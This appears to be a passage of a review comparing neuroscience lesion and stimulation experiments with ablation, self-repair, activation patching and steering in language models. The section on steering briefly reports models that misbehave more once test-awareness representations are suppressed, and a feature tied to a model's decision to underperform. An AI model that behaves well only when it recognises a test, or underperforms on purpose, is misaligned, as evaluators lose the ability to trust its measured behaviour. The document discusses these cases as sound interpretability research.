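Li and colleagues (2016) avoided some of these ambiguities by recording what happened inside the brain. Hu and colleagues use this experiment as a model of good reasoning. Mice had to remember during a delay which movement to make next. In both hemispheres, the activity of neurons in the anterior lateral motor cortex, which plans movements, predicted the choice. Each hemisphere might have maintained this activity alone, both might have done so redundantly, or each might have needed the other.

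Li and colleagues briefly silenced one hemisphere during the delay. This disrupted its activity, which quickly returned to the right pattern once the silencing ended. When they silenced both hemispheres, the pattern had not recovered by the end of the delay. The information needed for recovery must therefore have come from the other hemisphere. They also cut the fibres connecting the hemispheres and found that each could maintain the activity without the other. So the hemispheres are partly redundant, and the connection between them lets one correct the other. An experimenter who had silenced only one hemisphere and checked only whether the plan survived might have concluded that this hemisphere wasn't involved.

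### What replaces an ablated activation

Nobody can take a unit out of an artificial network and leave nothing in its place, because the next layer needs some number to multiply by its weights. Researchers have to choose that number. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) compares several choices, and each can put the network into a state that no ordinary input would produce:

| Method | The activation on input $x$ becomes | Why the result may be abnormal |
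|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | The part may never output anything near zero |
| Mean ablation | its average over a reference set of inputs | The average of very different values may never occur |
| Resample ablation | its value on another, randomly chosen input | The value is normal but may not fit the other activations |
| Optimal ablation | the constant that does least harm to performance | The part may never output this constant |

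For instance, a unit that outputs −1 for singular nouns and 1 for plural nouns averages 0 if both are equally common, but it never outputs 0. Resampling would give it one of its normal values, but that value might indicate a plural noun while the rest of the network processes a singular noun.

The methods also remove different things. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that mean and resample ablation delete only the information that varies across the reference inputs. This is useful for studying one task, because whatever the inputs share, such as basic grammar, stays in place. In the network with outputs $ax$ and $bx^2$, mean ablation would replace $a$ and $b$ with 1, which they already output, so the perfect double dissociation would disappear.

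*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that zero has no reason to be a neutral value for a component. In transformers, the type of network behind most language models, setting a component's output to zero (zero ablation) tends to do more damage than setting it to its average (mean ablation). *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that maintaining performance required keeping more components when the others were set to zero rather than to their averages. But in image networks, Morcos and colleagues found that setting feature maps to zero did significantly less damage than setting them to their averages. This is probably because many units in such networks output exactly zero on many inputs, so zero is a normal value for them.

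### Self-repair in language models

The best-studied case of compensation in a language model involves attention heads, the parts of a transformer that copy information from one token to another. In a task called indirect object identification, the model is given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues (2023) identified a circuit for this task in GPT-2 small, in which three of the model's 144 attention heads, called "name movers", help write the correct name to the output.

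Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removed the three name movers and measured the change in the margin, which is the score of the correct name minus the score of the other name. The margin averages 2.57 in the intact model, and the removal lowers it by only 0.28. After this removal, the direct contribution of eight other heads, which Wang and colleagues had labelled backup name movers, rises from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the damage from removing each group alone. The maximum of two copies produces this kind of positive interaction.

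In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same behaviour in a much larger model, Chinchilla 7B, on 1,209 factual prompts. They measured a layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is how much the output would change if the layer's contribution were removed and every other part stayed the same. The total effect is the change when later parts can respond. They expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, because an ablation might also break later parts, but for most prompts and layers it was smaller.

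When McGrath and colleagues ablated one attention layer in Chinchilla 7B, a later attention layer often contributed more. They named this the Hydra effect. Some later layers that normally lowered the score of the model's preferred answer also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where the response was strongest, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score. Wang and colleagues had suggested that backup heads develop because of dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network, but Chinchilla 7B was trained without it, so dropout can't be necessary for this kind of compensation.

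Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested whether this also happens with single heads on ordinary text. They defined self-repair for a token as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect},$$

where the logit is the model's score for the correct next token. If a head directly adds 0.5 to that score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. Many heads in the later layers of models from several families showed self-repair, but rarely enough to restore the whole effect. The amount also varied enormously from token to token for the same head. On some tokens the repair was larger than the original contribution, so the model did better without the head.

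Part of this repair comes from rescaling rather than from backup by other components. Before producing its scores, a transformer divides its final activation vector by a measure of the vector's size. Removing a head usually makes the vector smaller, so everything that remains is scaled up. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, though they treat the figure as a rough indication. For one head in the last attention layer of a small model, only the rescaling could respond to the removal, yet zero-ablating that head alone still sometimes raised the score of the correct token. Removing a helpful part also had the opposite of the expected effect in Sprague's cats, but only after an earlier lesion.

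They also found neurons that had been partly cancelling the ablated head's effect. If a head adds 1 to a score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head removes both contributions, so the score falls by 0.3 instead of 1. The formula counts the 0.7 difference as self-repair, although no other part has taken over the head's work. The neurons involved differed between prompts. For one head in a small model, no single neuron ranked among the top ten for repair on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

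### Backups and counterweights

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that the parts that seem to repair a model are doing the same thing they do in the intact model. On this account, the parts are not backups that wait for a failure and then switch on. The researchers studied four language models that judged statements true or false, and paired each statement with one that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, one or two neurons carried between 53% and 57% of the total effect on the verdict.

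Instead of deleting these core neurons, the researchers set them to a series of values. Let $a$ be a core neuron's activation on a statement, $a'$ its activation on the partner and $m$ the midpoint of the two. They set the neuron to

$$m + \lambda\,\frac{a - a'}{2},$$

so the dose $\lambda = 1$ leaves it unchanged, $\lambda = 0$ removes the difference between true and false, and $\lambda = -1$ gives it the partner's value. For each later neuron or direction $r$ they then measured its contribution to the verdict, $E_r$. Between −1 and 1, the contribution followed a roughly straight line,

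$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda.$$

If $\gamma_r$ is negative, $r$ contributes more to the verdict as the core's signal weakens. Ahmad and colleagues call such parts counterweights. Of the 81 later directions they tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. They fitted the lines to three doses, and the lines also predicted the contributions at two intermediate doses fairly well. A part that switched on only after a failure would have produced a flat line followed by a sudden rise.

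An ordinary ablation, which sets a neuron to zero, can apply very different doses to different pairs of statements. If the neuron's activation is 1 on a statement and −1 on its partner, zeroing it gives $\lambda = 0$. If the activations are 5 and 3, zeroing it gives $\lambda = -4$, which pushes the activation far past the partner's value.

This account fits the GPT-2 heads reasonably well. They already contributed 0.57 directly before the ablation, and Rushing and Nanda note that the backup heads also move names in ordinary text. In the GPT-2 circuit, seven of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test followed a straight line, and all seven were counterweights. But the evidence from larger models comes from one true-or-false task, and the researchers chose the directions because their output weights favoured or suppressed words related to truth. Contributions also stopped following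 the line at doses beyond −1. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response they checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate, perhaps because deleting a value shrinks the activation vector, while swapping it may not.

Why models have such parts remains unclear. McGrath and colleagues point out that protection against ablation is useless in normal operation, when nobody ablates the model. They speculate that training may occasionally break parts and so favor robustness. Rushing and Nanda suggest that each layer may correct errors remaining in a provisional answer from earlier layers, so a later head would do a job whenever an earlier head had not. They also give evidence against this idea, including that some heads don't seem to undergo self-repair.

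### Repair without learning

All of this happens without learning, within one forward pass, a network's single run from input to output. The closest parallel in brains is the mouse experiment by Li and colleagues, in which one hemisphere restored the other's activity within a single delay.

Ablation therefore resembles sudden silencing more than a permanent lesion. A finch's HVC readjusted within days of losing its input, but a network's later layers never readjust, however many inputs the experimenter runs. If a behaviour fails after an ablation, it may be because later layers are receiving activations unlike any they received in training. To find out whether the network could manage without the part, a researcher would have to train it further, and the result would then describe a different network.

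### Experiments that allow for compensation

An experimenter who suspects redundancy can remove several parts together. Testing all pairs of GPT-2 small's 144 heads would take 10,296 ablations, and testing all possible groups is infeasible. Gong and colleagues reduce the work by starting from a set of parts already known to matter. They measure how much the output changes when they remove another head, first with the known set in place and then without it. A head is a backup if removing it changes the output much more when the known set is absent. They prove that a completely dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant part in every measurement of single parts in the intact model, so the second measurement is needed to tell them apart.

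This method ranked the eight documented backups above other heads with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the AUROC fell to about 0.40, so the result depends on which heads are removed. The evidence beyond this circuit is weaker. In 12 tests on four mechanisms, the ranking agreed with an independent measure of repair in 11, but the average correlation was only 0.123.

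In an artificial network, the experimenter can also remove a part and freeze chosen later parts, holding them at the values they had in the intact run so that they cannot respond. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and froze the eight documented backups, the margin fell by a further 0.57. Freezing the eight heads that their own method ranked highest lowered it by 0.90, which suggests that the documented list leaves out some of the heads that repair the circuit. Rushing and Nanda recommend also freezing the rescaling factor, and avoiding zero ablation because it changes the size of the activation vector most.

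Freezing and joint removal detect different kinds of compensation. If the neuron that subtracts 0.7 is frozen at −0.7, removing the head lowers the score by the full 1. In the network with $y = \max(h_1, h_2)$, freezing $h_2$ changes nothing, because $h_2$ is already at 1 and stays there when $h_1$ is removed. Only removing both units reveals the redundancy. Frozen values also come from a run in which the removed part was present, so combining them with the removal may again create a state that no input would produce.

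Even a correct measure of how much a part matters doesn't show what the part does. To test a proposed operation, Hu and colleagues recommend predicting which intermediate quantities should change, and where and when. If the name movers copy "Mary" to the output, removing them should immediately lower the support for "Mary" at their own layers, even if later heads then restore the answer. If the name movers only provide a condition that later heads need, removing them should leave the support at their own layers unchanged and lower it in later layers. The final margin might be the same in both cases. Otchy and colleagues could explain the finches' recovery because they had listened to the song and also recorded from HVC.

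## What forcing or swapping activity shows

An experimenter can impose activity on a part of a system, instead of removing the part, and see what the system does. Neuroscientists do this by stimulating neurons with a current or with light, and interpretability researchers do it by steering and patching. If an imposed pattern produces behaviour B, they often infer that the same pattern carries the information behind B when nobody intervenes. This inference from sufficiency goes beyond the experiment, which shows only that the pattern is enough to produce B. The pattern may never occur without intervention, or the system may normally produce B in some other way.

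### Stimulating motion neurons

In 1990 Salzman, Britten and Newsome reported an experiment in which the inference is well supported. Newsome, Britten and colleagues (1990) describe it in *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception*, together with related work on MT, the motion area that Katz and colleagues later silenced. More than 90% of MT neurons respond selectively to a direction of motion, and neurons that prefer the same direction are grouped in columns.

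Monkeys watched a cloud of dots in which some moved together in one of two opposite directions and the rest moved at random. They then looked at one of two lights to report the direction. On a random half of the trials, the researchers passed a weak current through an electrode placed among neurons that responded most strongly to motion in one of the two directions. If the monkeys' judgements depend on these neurons, the current should make the monkeys choose that direction more often.

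The researchers tested 62 sites in three monkeys. The current had a statistically significant effect at 30 of them, and at 29 of those 30 it shifted the monkeys' choices towards the preferred direction. At one site the current changed the monkey's choices as much as moving an extra 7.7% of the dots in the preferred direction would have, and at another site the equivalent figure was 20.1%.

The evidence suggests that the current didn't simply trigger an eye movement towards one of the lights. The positions of the lights varied widely between experiments and had no systematic relation to any direction of motion. The effect of the current shrank greatly or disappeared when the dots appeared in a part of the visual field that the stimulated neurons don't cover. In one case the electrode passed two sites a quarter of a millimetre apart whose neurons preferred opposite directions, and stimulating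 them biased the choices in opposite directions.

This last result is evidence that MT does more than supply a general drive to another area where the critical signals lie. Newsome and colleagues point out that lesions had left this permissive role possible, even though damage to MT raised the share of dots that had to move together by a factor of three to eight. A general drive would not push choices one way at one site and the other way a quarter of a millimetre further on.

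Recordings showed that the natural signal is also good enough for the task. For 76% of 60 neurons, the weakest motion that the neuron's firing could distinguish was within a factor of two of the weakest that the monkey could. The case for MT therefore rests on its neurons' natural activity as well as on the effects of stimulation. Ditterich, Mazurek and Shadlen (2003) later found that stimulating MT also made decisions for the preferred direction faster and decisions for the opposite direction slower, as expected if the current added to the evidence. Newsome and colleagues had chosen dots that suited MT neurons, and they limit their conclusion to this task rather than claim that all perception of motion depends on MT.

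### Natural and artificial patterns

Electrical stimulation often makes neurons fire in patterns that no visual scene would produce. Cicmil and Krug (2015), in *Playing the electric light orchestra*, review what people report when researchers stimulate their visual cortex. Stimulation around V1 makes people see a small spot of light, "like a star in the sky", and some describe its colour as unreal. The spot's position fits V1's map of the visual field, so the experiment reveals something about V1's normal organisation, but it would be wrong to infer that V1 normally represents isolated stars.

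Results from later areas are less consistent. In one study, stimulation caused face-related hallucinations or disrupted the naming of familiar faces at two thirds of face-selective sites. In another, stimulating the face area produced either nothing or a simple spot of light.

Jazayeri and Afraz (2017), in *Navigating the Neural Space in Search of the Neural Code*, describe the difference between natural and artificial patterns geometrically, using a space where each neuron has an axis and each pattern of activity is a point. Activity during a task usually fills only a small part of this space, which they call the intrinsic manifold. If two neurons always fire at equal rates, for example, their manifold is a diagonal line. Raising both rates equally moves the activity along the line, while raising only one moves it off the line, into a state the system never normally enters.

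Stimulating an MT column probably keeps activity fairly close to the manifold. The neurons in a column have similar preferences and their activity normally rises and falls together, so exciting them all with a crude current resembles a natural change. The monkeys were also watching dots, so the current modified an existing visual response. But the pattern is still unnatural for the brain as a whole, because the retina sends no matching signal for the extra motion.

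Jazayeri and Afraz argue that if an off-manifold push doesn't change behaviour, researchers learn very little, because the right neurons may have received the wrong pattern. They note that the push may also have strange effects. When researchers stimulated spots on the retina about as wide as a single colour receptor, people reported a wide range of colours, including some they had never seen before. An experimenter who began studying colour vision this way could have missed that it depends on three types of receptor.

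However, if an off-manifold push changes behaviour selectively, they count this as evidence that the neurons contain the signal that controls the behaviour. They add that the result may even show that the unnatural part of the push was irrelevant. An artificial network with three hidden units shows how that second conclusion can be wrong.

### Patching and steering, step by step

Activation patching often copies a component's whole activation from one run into another. If the researcher thinks that the information lies along a single direction $\hat v$ of length one, they can copy only that part. Let $h_A$ be the activation vector on the source input and $h_B$ the vector on the input to be changed. The patched vector is

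$$h_B' = h_B + (h_A\cdot\hat v - h_B\cdot\hat v)\,\hat v.$$

Swapping activity along a direction $\hat v$ produces an activation with the source run's value along $\hat v$ and the original run's values in every perpendicular direction. Both runs are ordinary, but there may be no input that produces this combination.

Steering has no source run. The researcher chooses a strength $\alpha$ and computes

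$$h' = h + \alpha\hat v.$$

Steering can easily take activity beyond its natural range because the researcher chooses the size of the change, whereas in a patch along a direction, two real inputs determine it.

### A silent unit that changes the output

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, built a network that computes

$$h = (x, 0, x),\qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3.$$

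The output always equals the input, which reaches it through $h_3$. The unit $h_1$ also copies the input but is not connected to the output. The unit $h_2$ is connected to the output but is inactive on every input.

We can also patch from an input of 5 into a run on 1 along the direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$, which combines the disconnected unit and the silent one. The activations are $(5,0,5)$ and $(1,0,1)$, so their values along the direction are $5/\sqrt2$ and $1/\sqrt2$. The difference is $4/\sqrt2$, and multiplying it by the direction gives $(2,2,0)$. Adding this to $(1,0,1)$ gives patched activations of $(3,2,1)$, so the output is $2\cdot2 + 1 = 5$, the same as for an input of 5.

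| Patched from the run on 5 into the run on 1 | Activations | Output |
|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_2$ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_1$ and $h_2$ completely | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_3$ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Patching along this direction changes the output because $h_1$ differs between the two runs and $h_2$ affects the output, although neither unit does both. The patch takes the difference in $h_1$ and writes half of it into $h_2$, which is never active in an ordinary run.

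In Jazayeri and Afraz's terms, the natural patterns lie on the line $(x,0,x)$, and the patch pushes the activity off it. The nearest natural pattern to $(3,2,1)$ is $(2,0,2)$, which would give an output of 2. The natural part of the push therefore accounts for 1 point of the 4-point rise in output, and the unnatural part accounts for the other 3. The three units together do contain the signal, but the selective effect does not show that the unnatural part was irrelevant.

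This direction also passes other common tests. The activation along it is $x/\sqrt2$, so a probe along it recovers the input perfectly. Setting that activation to zero changes the hidden activations to $(x/2, -x/2, x)$ and makes the output 0 on every input, which seems to show that the network needs the direction. Decoding, patching and ablation can therefore all suggest that the network uses this direction, even though the signal normally passes through $h_3$.

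### The same pattern in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues then looked for such directions in GPT-2 small on the task of completing "John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In Wang and colleagues' circuit, some attention heads signal the position of the repeated name, and the name movers use this signal to copy the other name. An MLP layer sits between these two groups of heads. It is a set of units that transforms each token's vector separately and adds the result to the running total. The signal can bypass this layer through the running total, and Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from it.

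Makelov and colleagues looked for directions that carry the signal using distributed alignment search, which trains a direction until patching along it changes the output in the desired way. They trained one direction among the MLP layer's hidden units and one in the running total. Then they removed the part of each direction that later components can't read, and also patched all the activations at each place. The table shows how much each patch reduced the correct name's margin over the other name. At 100% the two names score equally on average, and above 100% the wrong name tends to score higher.

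| Patch | MLP layer | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The trained direction without the disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All activations | −8% | 123.6% |

Patching the whole MLP layer slightly helped the model give the original answer, yet patching one direction inside it removed almost half of the margin. Removing the disconnected part of that direction eliminated most of the effect. The effect of the direction in the running total hardly depended on such a part. The comparison between the two columns isn't exact, because no direction in the running total is disconnected from everything that follows, so Makelov and colleagues instead removed the part that can't affect where the three name movers attend.

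An MLP layer can have many disconnected directions. This one has 3,072 hidden units but adds only 768 numbers to the running total, so changes along at least 2,304 dimensions don't affect its output. Makelov and colleagues argue that a misleading direction should exist in most MLP layers between two parts of a model that communicate through the running total. They tested their directions on new names and sentence templates, so the result isn't due to memorised examples. They also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers, which suggests that the effect doesn't depend on what the layer learned.

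### Whether this is an illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom developed distributed alignment search, rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They applied the test used on GPT-2 to the three-unit network and found that even $h_3$ fails it. The output depends on the hidden units only through $2h_2 + h_3$, so the connected part of any direction is its projection onto $(0,2,1)$. For $h_3$ this is $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Patching along that vector from 5 into 1 gives an output of 1.8, so four fifths of the effect is lost.

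That calculation uses the shortened vector, but the patching formula requires a direction of length one. After rescaling, the patched activations are $(1, 1.6, 1.8)$, the output is 5, and $h_3$ passes the test. But $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ then passes too, because removing its disconnected part also leaves $(0,2,1)$. Without rescaling, $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ gives 2.6 and does better than $h_3$. Either way, the test can't separate the good direction from the bad one in this network, so Wu and colleagues are right to distrust it there. It should be more informative in GPT-2, where the layer has 768 outputs and different directions generally have different connected parts.

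Wu and colleagues also question whether there is a single correct description of the network. Measure the activity of the first two units along $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ and $(1,-1,0)/\sqrt2$ instead of along $h_1$ and $h_2$. Both values are $x/\sqrt2$, and the output becomes

$$y = x - x + x.$$

The supposedly misleading direction supplies the first $x$, the other new direction cancels it, and $h_3$ supplies the last $x$. Patching the misleading direction replaces the first $x$ with 5 and leaves the others at 1, so the output is $5 - 1 + 1 = 5$. On this description, the patch reveals a real pathway that the other new direction normally cancels. Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction between good and bad directions is artificial in their small network, because rotating the axes can swap the two directions' roles.

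They reply that the parts of GPT-2 are not arbitrary axes. MLP layers and attention heads tend to do different work, and it would be surprising if almost every MLP layer along a signal's path had two strong contributions that cancel exactly. Cancellation does happen in language models, as the counterweights of Ahmad and colleagues show. But a counterweight responds to a signal that another part sends during ordinary runs. To show the same for the MLP layer, a researcher would need natural inputs on which the two contributions do not cancel, and neither side reports any.

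The two sides also disagree about how strong the GPT-2 evidence is. Patching along the MLP direction changed the model's preferred name in only 4.2% of cases. Wu and colleagues regard this as a failure to find any structure, and note that the margin in favor of the correct name can fall by half without changing the answer, for instance when that name's probability goes from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues answer that several parts usually contribute to a signal, so three parts with an effect of this size could together change the answer. Their measure is reasonable for detecting partial contributions, but nobody looking for a direction that controls the answer would have been satisfied with one that changed it so rarely.

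The remaining criticism is about location. Patching along the direction does change the output, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the MLP layer normally carries the name's position. Patching the whole layer is good evidence against this conclusion, just as patching $h_1$ and $h_2$ completely leaves the small network's output at 1. That evidence doesn't depend on the choice of axes inside the layer, though it does depend on treating the layer as a unit.

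### Where a fact is and where it can be changed

Earlier work on how language models store facts had shown the same gap between location and control. In 2022 Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to find where a model stores a fact such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. They added random noise to the model's representation of the subject, then restored activations from an undisturbed run to see which ones brought back the correct answer. They also developed an editing method, ROME, that changes the weights of one MLP layer to make the model give a new answer. Tracing seemed likely to identify the right layer to edit.

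In 2023 Hase and colleagues found that editing a fact in a language model could succeed even in layers where causal tracing indicated the fact was not stored. A successful edit therefore shows that changing a layer can make the model produce the new answer, but it doesn't show where the old answer came from.

Makelov and colleagues' explanation is that an edit can work through a normally inactive pathway, whether or not the layer stores the fact. ROME adds a fixed vector to the layer's output, scaled by how strongly the activations point in a chosen direction. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, they closely imitated this edit by intervening along a single direction. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the intervention had almost no effect on the probability of the new answer. Working this way isn't a fault in an editing method, whose purpose is to change the model.

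Makelov and colleagues also trained patching directions that replaced one landmark's city with another's. Wu and colleagues object that each direction was fitted to a single pair of facts and might not work for any other pair. If so, the directions may only return the source's answer. This is a fair criticism of the patching experiment, but it doesn't affect the comparison with ROME.

The noise in causal tracing can also cause unnatural activity. In 2024 Zhang and Nanda compared ways of doing activation patching and found that the choice of method could change which parts of a model looked important. They recommended replacing words in the prompt with similar ones instead of adding noise, because noise can put the model in a state unlike any that occurs in normal use. They also generally preferred to measure the difference between the scores of two answers, a kind of measure Makelov and colleagues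 used.

### Steering as evidence for a label

Patching $h_2$ has no effect, because $h_2$ is 0 in both runs, but steering it does change the output. Adding 2 to $h_2$ when the input is 1 raises the output to 5, and changing $h_2$ by a given amount changes the output twice as much as changing $h_3$ by the same amount. A researcher who labelled units by their steering effects would call $h_2$ the network's best representation of the input, although it never varies with the input.

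AI developers already use steering when they evaluate their models. When Anthropic evaluated Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, it suppressed internal representations linked to being tested, and the model then misbehaved more often in some tests. The model may have been behaving well partly because it recognised the tests. But a large enough push in almost any direction can disturb a model, which may also make it misbehave.

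Steering along random directions of the same length can rule out that any push of that size would have the same effect. But it is a weak test of whether the direction is labeled correctly. Jazayeri and Afraz note that a random push in a space with many dimensions overlaps very little with the few dimensions the system uses. A direction taken from the model's own activity will therefore often have a stronger effect than random ones, whatever it represents.

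Directions with unrelated labels are a stricter comparison than random directions. Compared only with random directions, even Nguyen and colleagues' Japanese-emoticon feature could have looked specific to the decision to underperform. To support the label "being tested", Heidari and colleagues' direction should raise mentions of testing more than directions for, say, exams, formal language or suspicion do.

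The strength of the push also matters. Heidari and colleagues' full-strength pushes were much larger than the differences between real prompts. A better experiment would patch the natural difference from one prompt into its matched partner and check whether the behaviour changes by about as much as it differs between the two original runs. Makelov and colleagues recommend patching in the running total, because no signal at a token can go around a patch there. They also recommend checking which earlier parts write to the direction and which later parts read it. For their direction in the running total, the heads known to send the position signal wrote to it, and its cosine with the direction to which the name movers' attention is most sensitive was 0.78. This supports the label much better than the steering effect alone, because both ends of the pathway are active when nobody intervenes.

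## The microprocessor experiment

Researchers can test a method by applying it to a system they already understand. A network with two or three units can expose a single fault, but people who use the method can reply that real systems are different. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested neuroscience's methods on a much larger system that engineers understand completely, a 1970s microprocessor with 3,510 transistors. They could record and alter every transistor, and they applied seven kinds of analysis commonly used on brains. The results looked surprisingly like results from brains, but they didn't explain how the chip works.

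### Lazebnik's radio

Jonas and Kording took inspiration from Lazebnik's well-known essay about cell biology, *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (2002). Lazebnik recalled his mathematics teacher's advice to test an approach on a problem with a known solution. He imagined biologists trying to repair a transistor radio with about a hundred components, knowing only that it was a box that should play music.

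The biologists would buy many identical radios, sort the parts by shape and colour, and remove them one at a time. Someone would find that removing one wire silences the radio. The wire leads to a long, extendable metal object, which they would name the Most Important Component. A student elsewhere would find that some radios work without this object but need a different one, made of graphite. After a long dispute, a third researcher would discover a switch that determines which object a radio needs. The two objects are presumably aerials, but the biologists could document every removal without learning what an aerial does.

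Their catalogue would help them find a part that had visibly burned out, but not several adjustable parts that were out of tune, because those look normal and their connections are intact. Lazebnik thinks a trained repairman would succeed because engineers share a precise language. A circuit diagram gives the value of each component and lets an engineer recognise modules, such as an amplifier, in an unfamiliar device. He also rejects the excuse that cells are too complex for such methods. An approach that does badly on a simple system, he argues, is unlikely to do better on a complex one. Jonas and Kording's warning to neuroscientists depends on the same premise.

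### A chip with three behaviours

They wanted something more like a nervous system than a radio is, and chose the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. An almost identical chip ran Atari's first popular games console. A group called Visual6502 had dissolved the chip's packaging in hot acid, photographed the silicon under a microscope and worked out how all the transistors connect. A simulator built from this wiring diagram gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire at each moment. *Predictive coding and stochastic resonance as fundamental principles of auditory perception* (2022) describes the study as carrying out a thought experiment Brown had proposed earlier.

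The chip's three "behaviours" were the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Nobody played them, because the simulator was too slow and no one had yet reconstructed the hardware for the controls. Jonas and Kording simulated ten seconds of each game, which produced more than 250 frames.

Computer science students learn how a processor works, so the researchers could say in advance what a good explanation would look like. The processor repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out. If the instruction is to add two numbers held in registers (small stores for one byte each), the decoder activates the arithmetic unit, which adds them and stores the result. The arithmetic unit contains an eight-bit adder made of one-bit adders, which are made of logic gates, and each gate consists of a few transistors. A useful analysis should bring a researcher closer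 to understanding this hierarchy, in which every module has known inputs and outputs and a known rule that connects them.

### From wiring to types of transistor

Jonas and Kording had already analysed part of the chip's wiring in *Automatic discovery of cell types and microcircuitry from neural connectomics* (2014). They used an algorithm to group transistors in the region with the registers X, Y and S, based on their positions and connections. One group contained the clocked transistors, which hold a stored bit. Two others were mostly inverters, which turn 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. Another group controlled when the three registers read from or write to a shared set of wires. The 2014 paper presents this as a success because computer architects would recognise the types.

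In 2017, Jonas and Kording called the same result "superficially impressive" and said it brought them nowhere near an understanding of the processor. The two judgements are compatible, because learning that a transistor belongs to an inverter is real progress but doesn't show what the register stores or how an instruction uses it. They also stressed that the wiring diagram made the simulation possible. A brain's wiring diagram would provide less, because every transistor on the chip follows the same known rule, while neurons differ and researchers cannot yet measure the rule for each one.

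### The Donkey Kong transistor

For the lesion study, Jonas and Kording forced the input of one transistor high and started each game. A transistor acts as a switch that conducts when its input is high, so this left it permanently on. They counted a game as lost if the system didn't draw the game's first frame. They repeated this for every transistor.

| Games lost | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
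| All three | 1,560 |
| Two | 200 |
| One | 186 |
| None | 1,565 |

The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors, so at least one of them is slightly wrong.

Jonas and Kording point out that transistors implement simple functions such as addition and that none of them specialises in a game. They therefore reject the lesion inference that some of the 186 are Donkey Kong transistors. Suppose that forcing a certain transistor on makes the adder give wrong answers only when both numbers are at least 128. If Donkey Kong adds two such numbers before its first frame and the other games don't, only Donkey Kong fails. A fourth game that did the same would fail too, and the transistor would no longer look specific to Donkey Kong, although the chip hadn't changed. The processor reads the game from memory, one instruction at a time, and doesn't store it.

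They disabled each transistor by forcing it on, which adds another problem. If a transistor is on throughout start-up anyway, forcing it on changes nothing, so it counts among the 1,565 even if switching it off would stop every game. A transistor that should stay off may stop a game when forced on, because it connects two wires that should be separate. The counts therefore show which transistors cause a failure when stuck on, not which ones the games need. The same problem arises in artificial networks when researchers choose a value to replace an ablated activation. The test is also coarse, since a game counts as intact even if it crashes after drawing its first frame.

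### Recording the transistors at work

The remaining five analyses used recordings. To make transistors comparable to neurons, Jonas and Kording treated each switch from off to on as a spike, the brief electrical pulse that neurons use to signal.

Jonas and Kording first measured tuning curves. For each transistor, they counted the spikes in the 100 time steps before each pixel appeared and plotted this rate against the pixel's brightness. A few transistors were strongly tuned, some to a single brightness. But none of the five they show is directly related to the pixel's brightness. They think the tuning probably comes from differences between stages of the game. For instance, if the program runs a counting loop while the screen is dark, the transistors involved in counting will appear to be tuned to dark pixels.

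Next, they looked at correlations among 64 transistors during the start of Space Invaders. Most pairs were only weakly correlated, but far more transistors switched on together at certain moments than independence would predict. A group can be strongly dependent even when its pairs are weakly correlated. For example, suppose a logic gate takes two random bits, $a$ and $b$, and outputs $c$, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Every pair is uncorrelated, but any two of the bits determine the third. Neuroscientists have found weak pairwise correlations alongside strong coordination in neurons, and often take them as a clue to how neurons interact. The transistors produced similar statistics even though they interact in a very simple way.

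Jonas and Kording also averaged the switching within regions of the chip, much as an electrode or scanner combines the activity of many neurons. The averages showed rhythms that differed between regions, and their power fell with frequency roughly as it does in brain recordings. Some neuroscientists take such rhythms as evidence of how brain regions communicate, and the power pattern as a sign that the brain is near a critical point between order and disorder. On the chip, the rhythms were by-products of the computation, and their frequencies and locations revealed little about how information flowed.

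The researchers then used these averages to look for influence between five places: two parts of the instruction decoder, the status bits, the registers and the accumulator (the register that holds results of arithmetic). They used Granger causality, which compares two predictions of a signal $Y$. One uses only the past of $Y$, and the other also uses the past of a second signal $X$. If adding $X$ improves the prediction, then $X$ "Granger-causes" $Y$. They used the conditional version, in which both predictions also include the other recorded signals, so that a recorded common cause doesn't create a false link.

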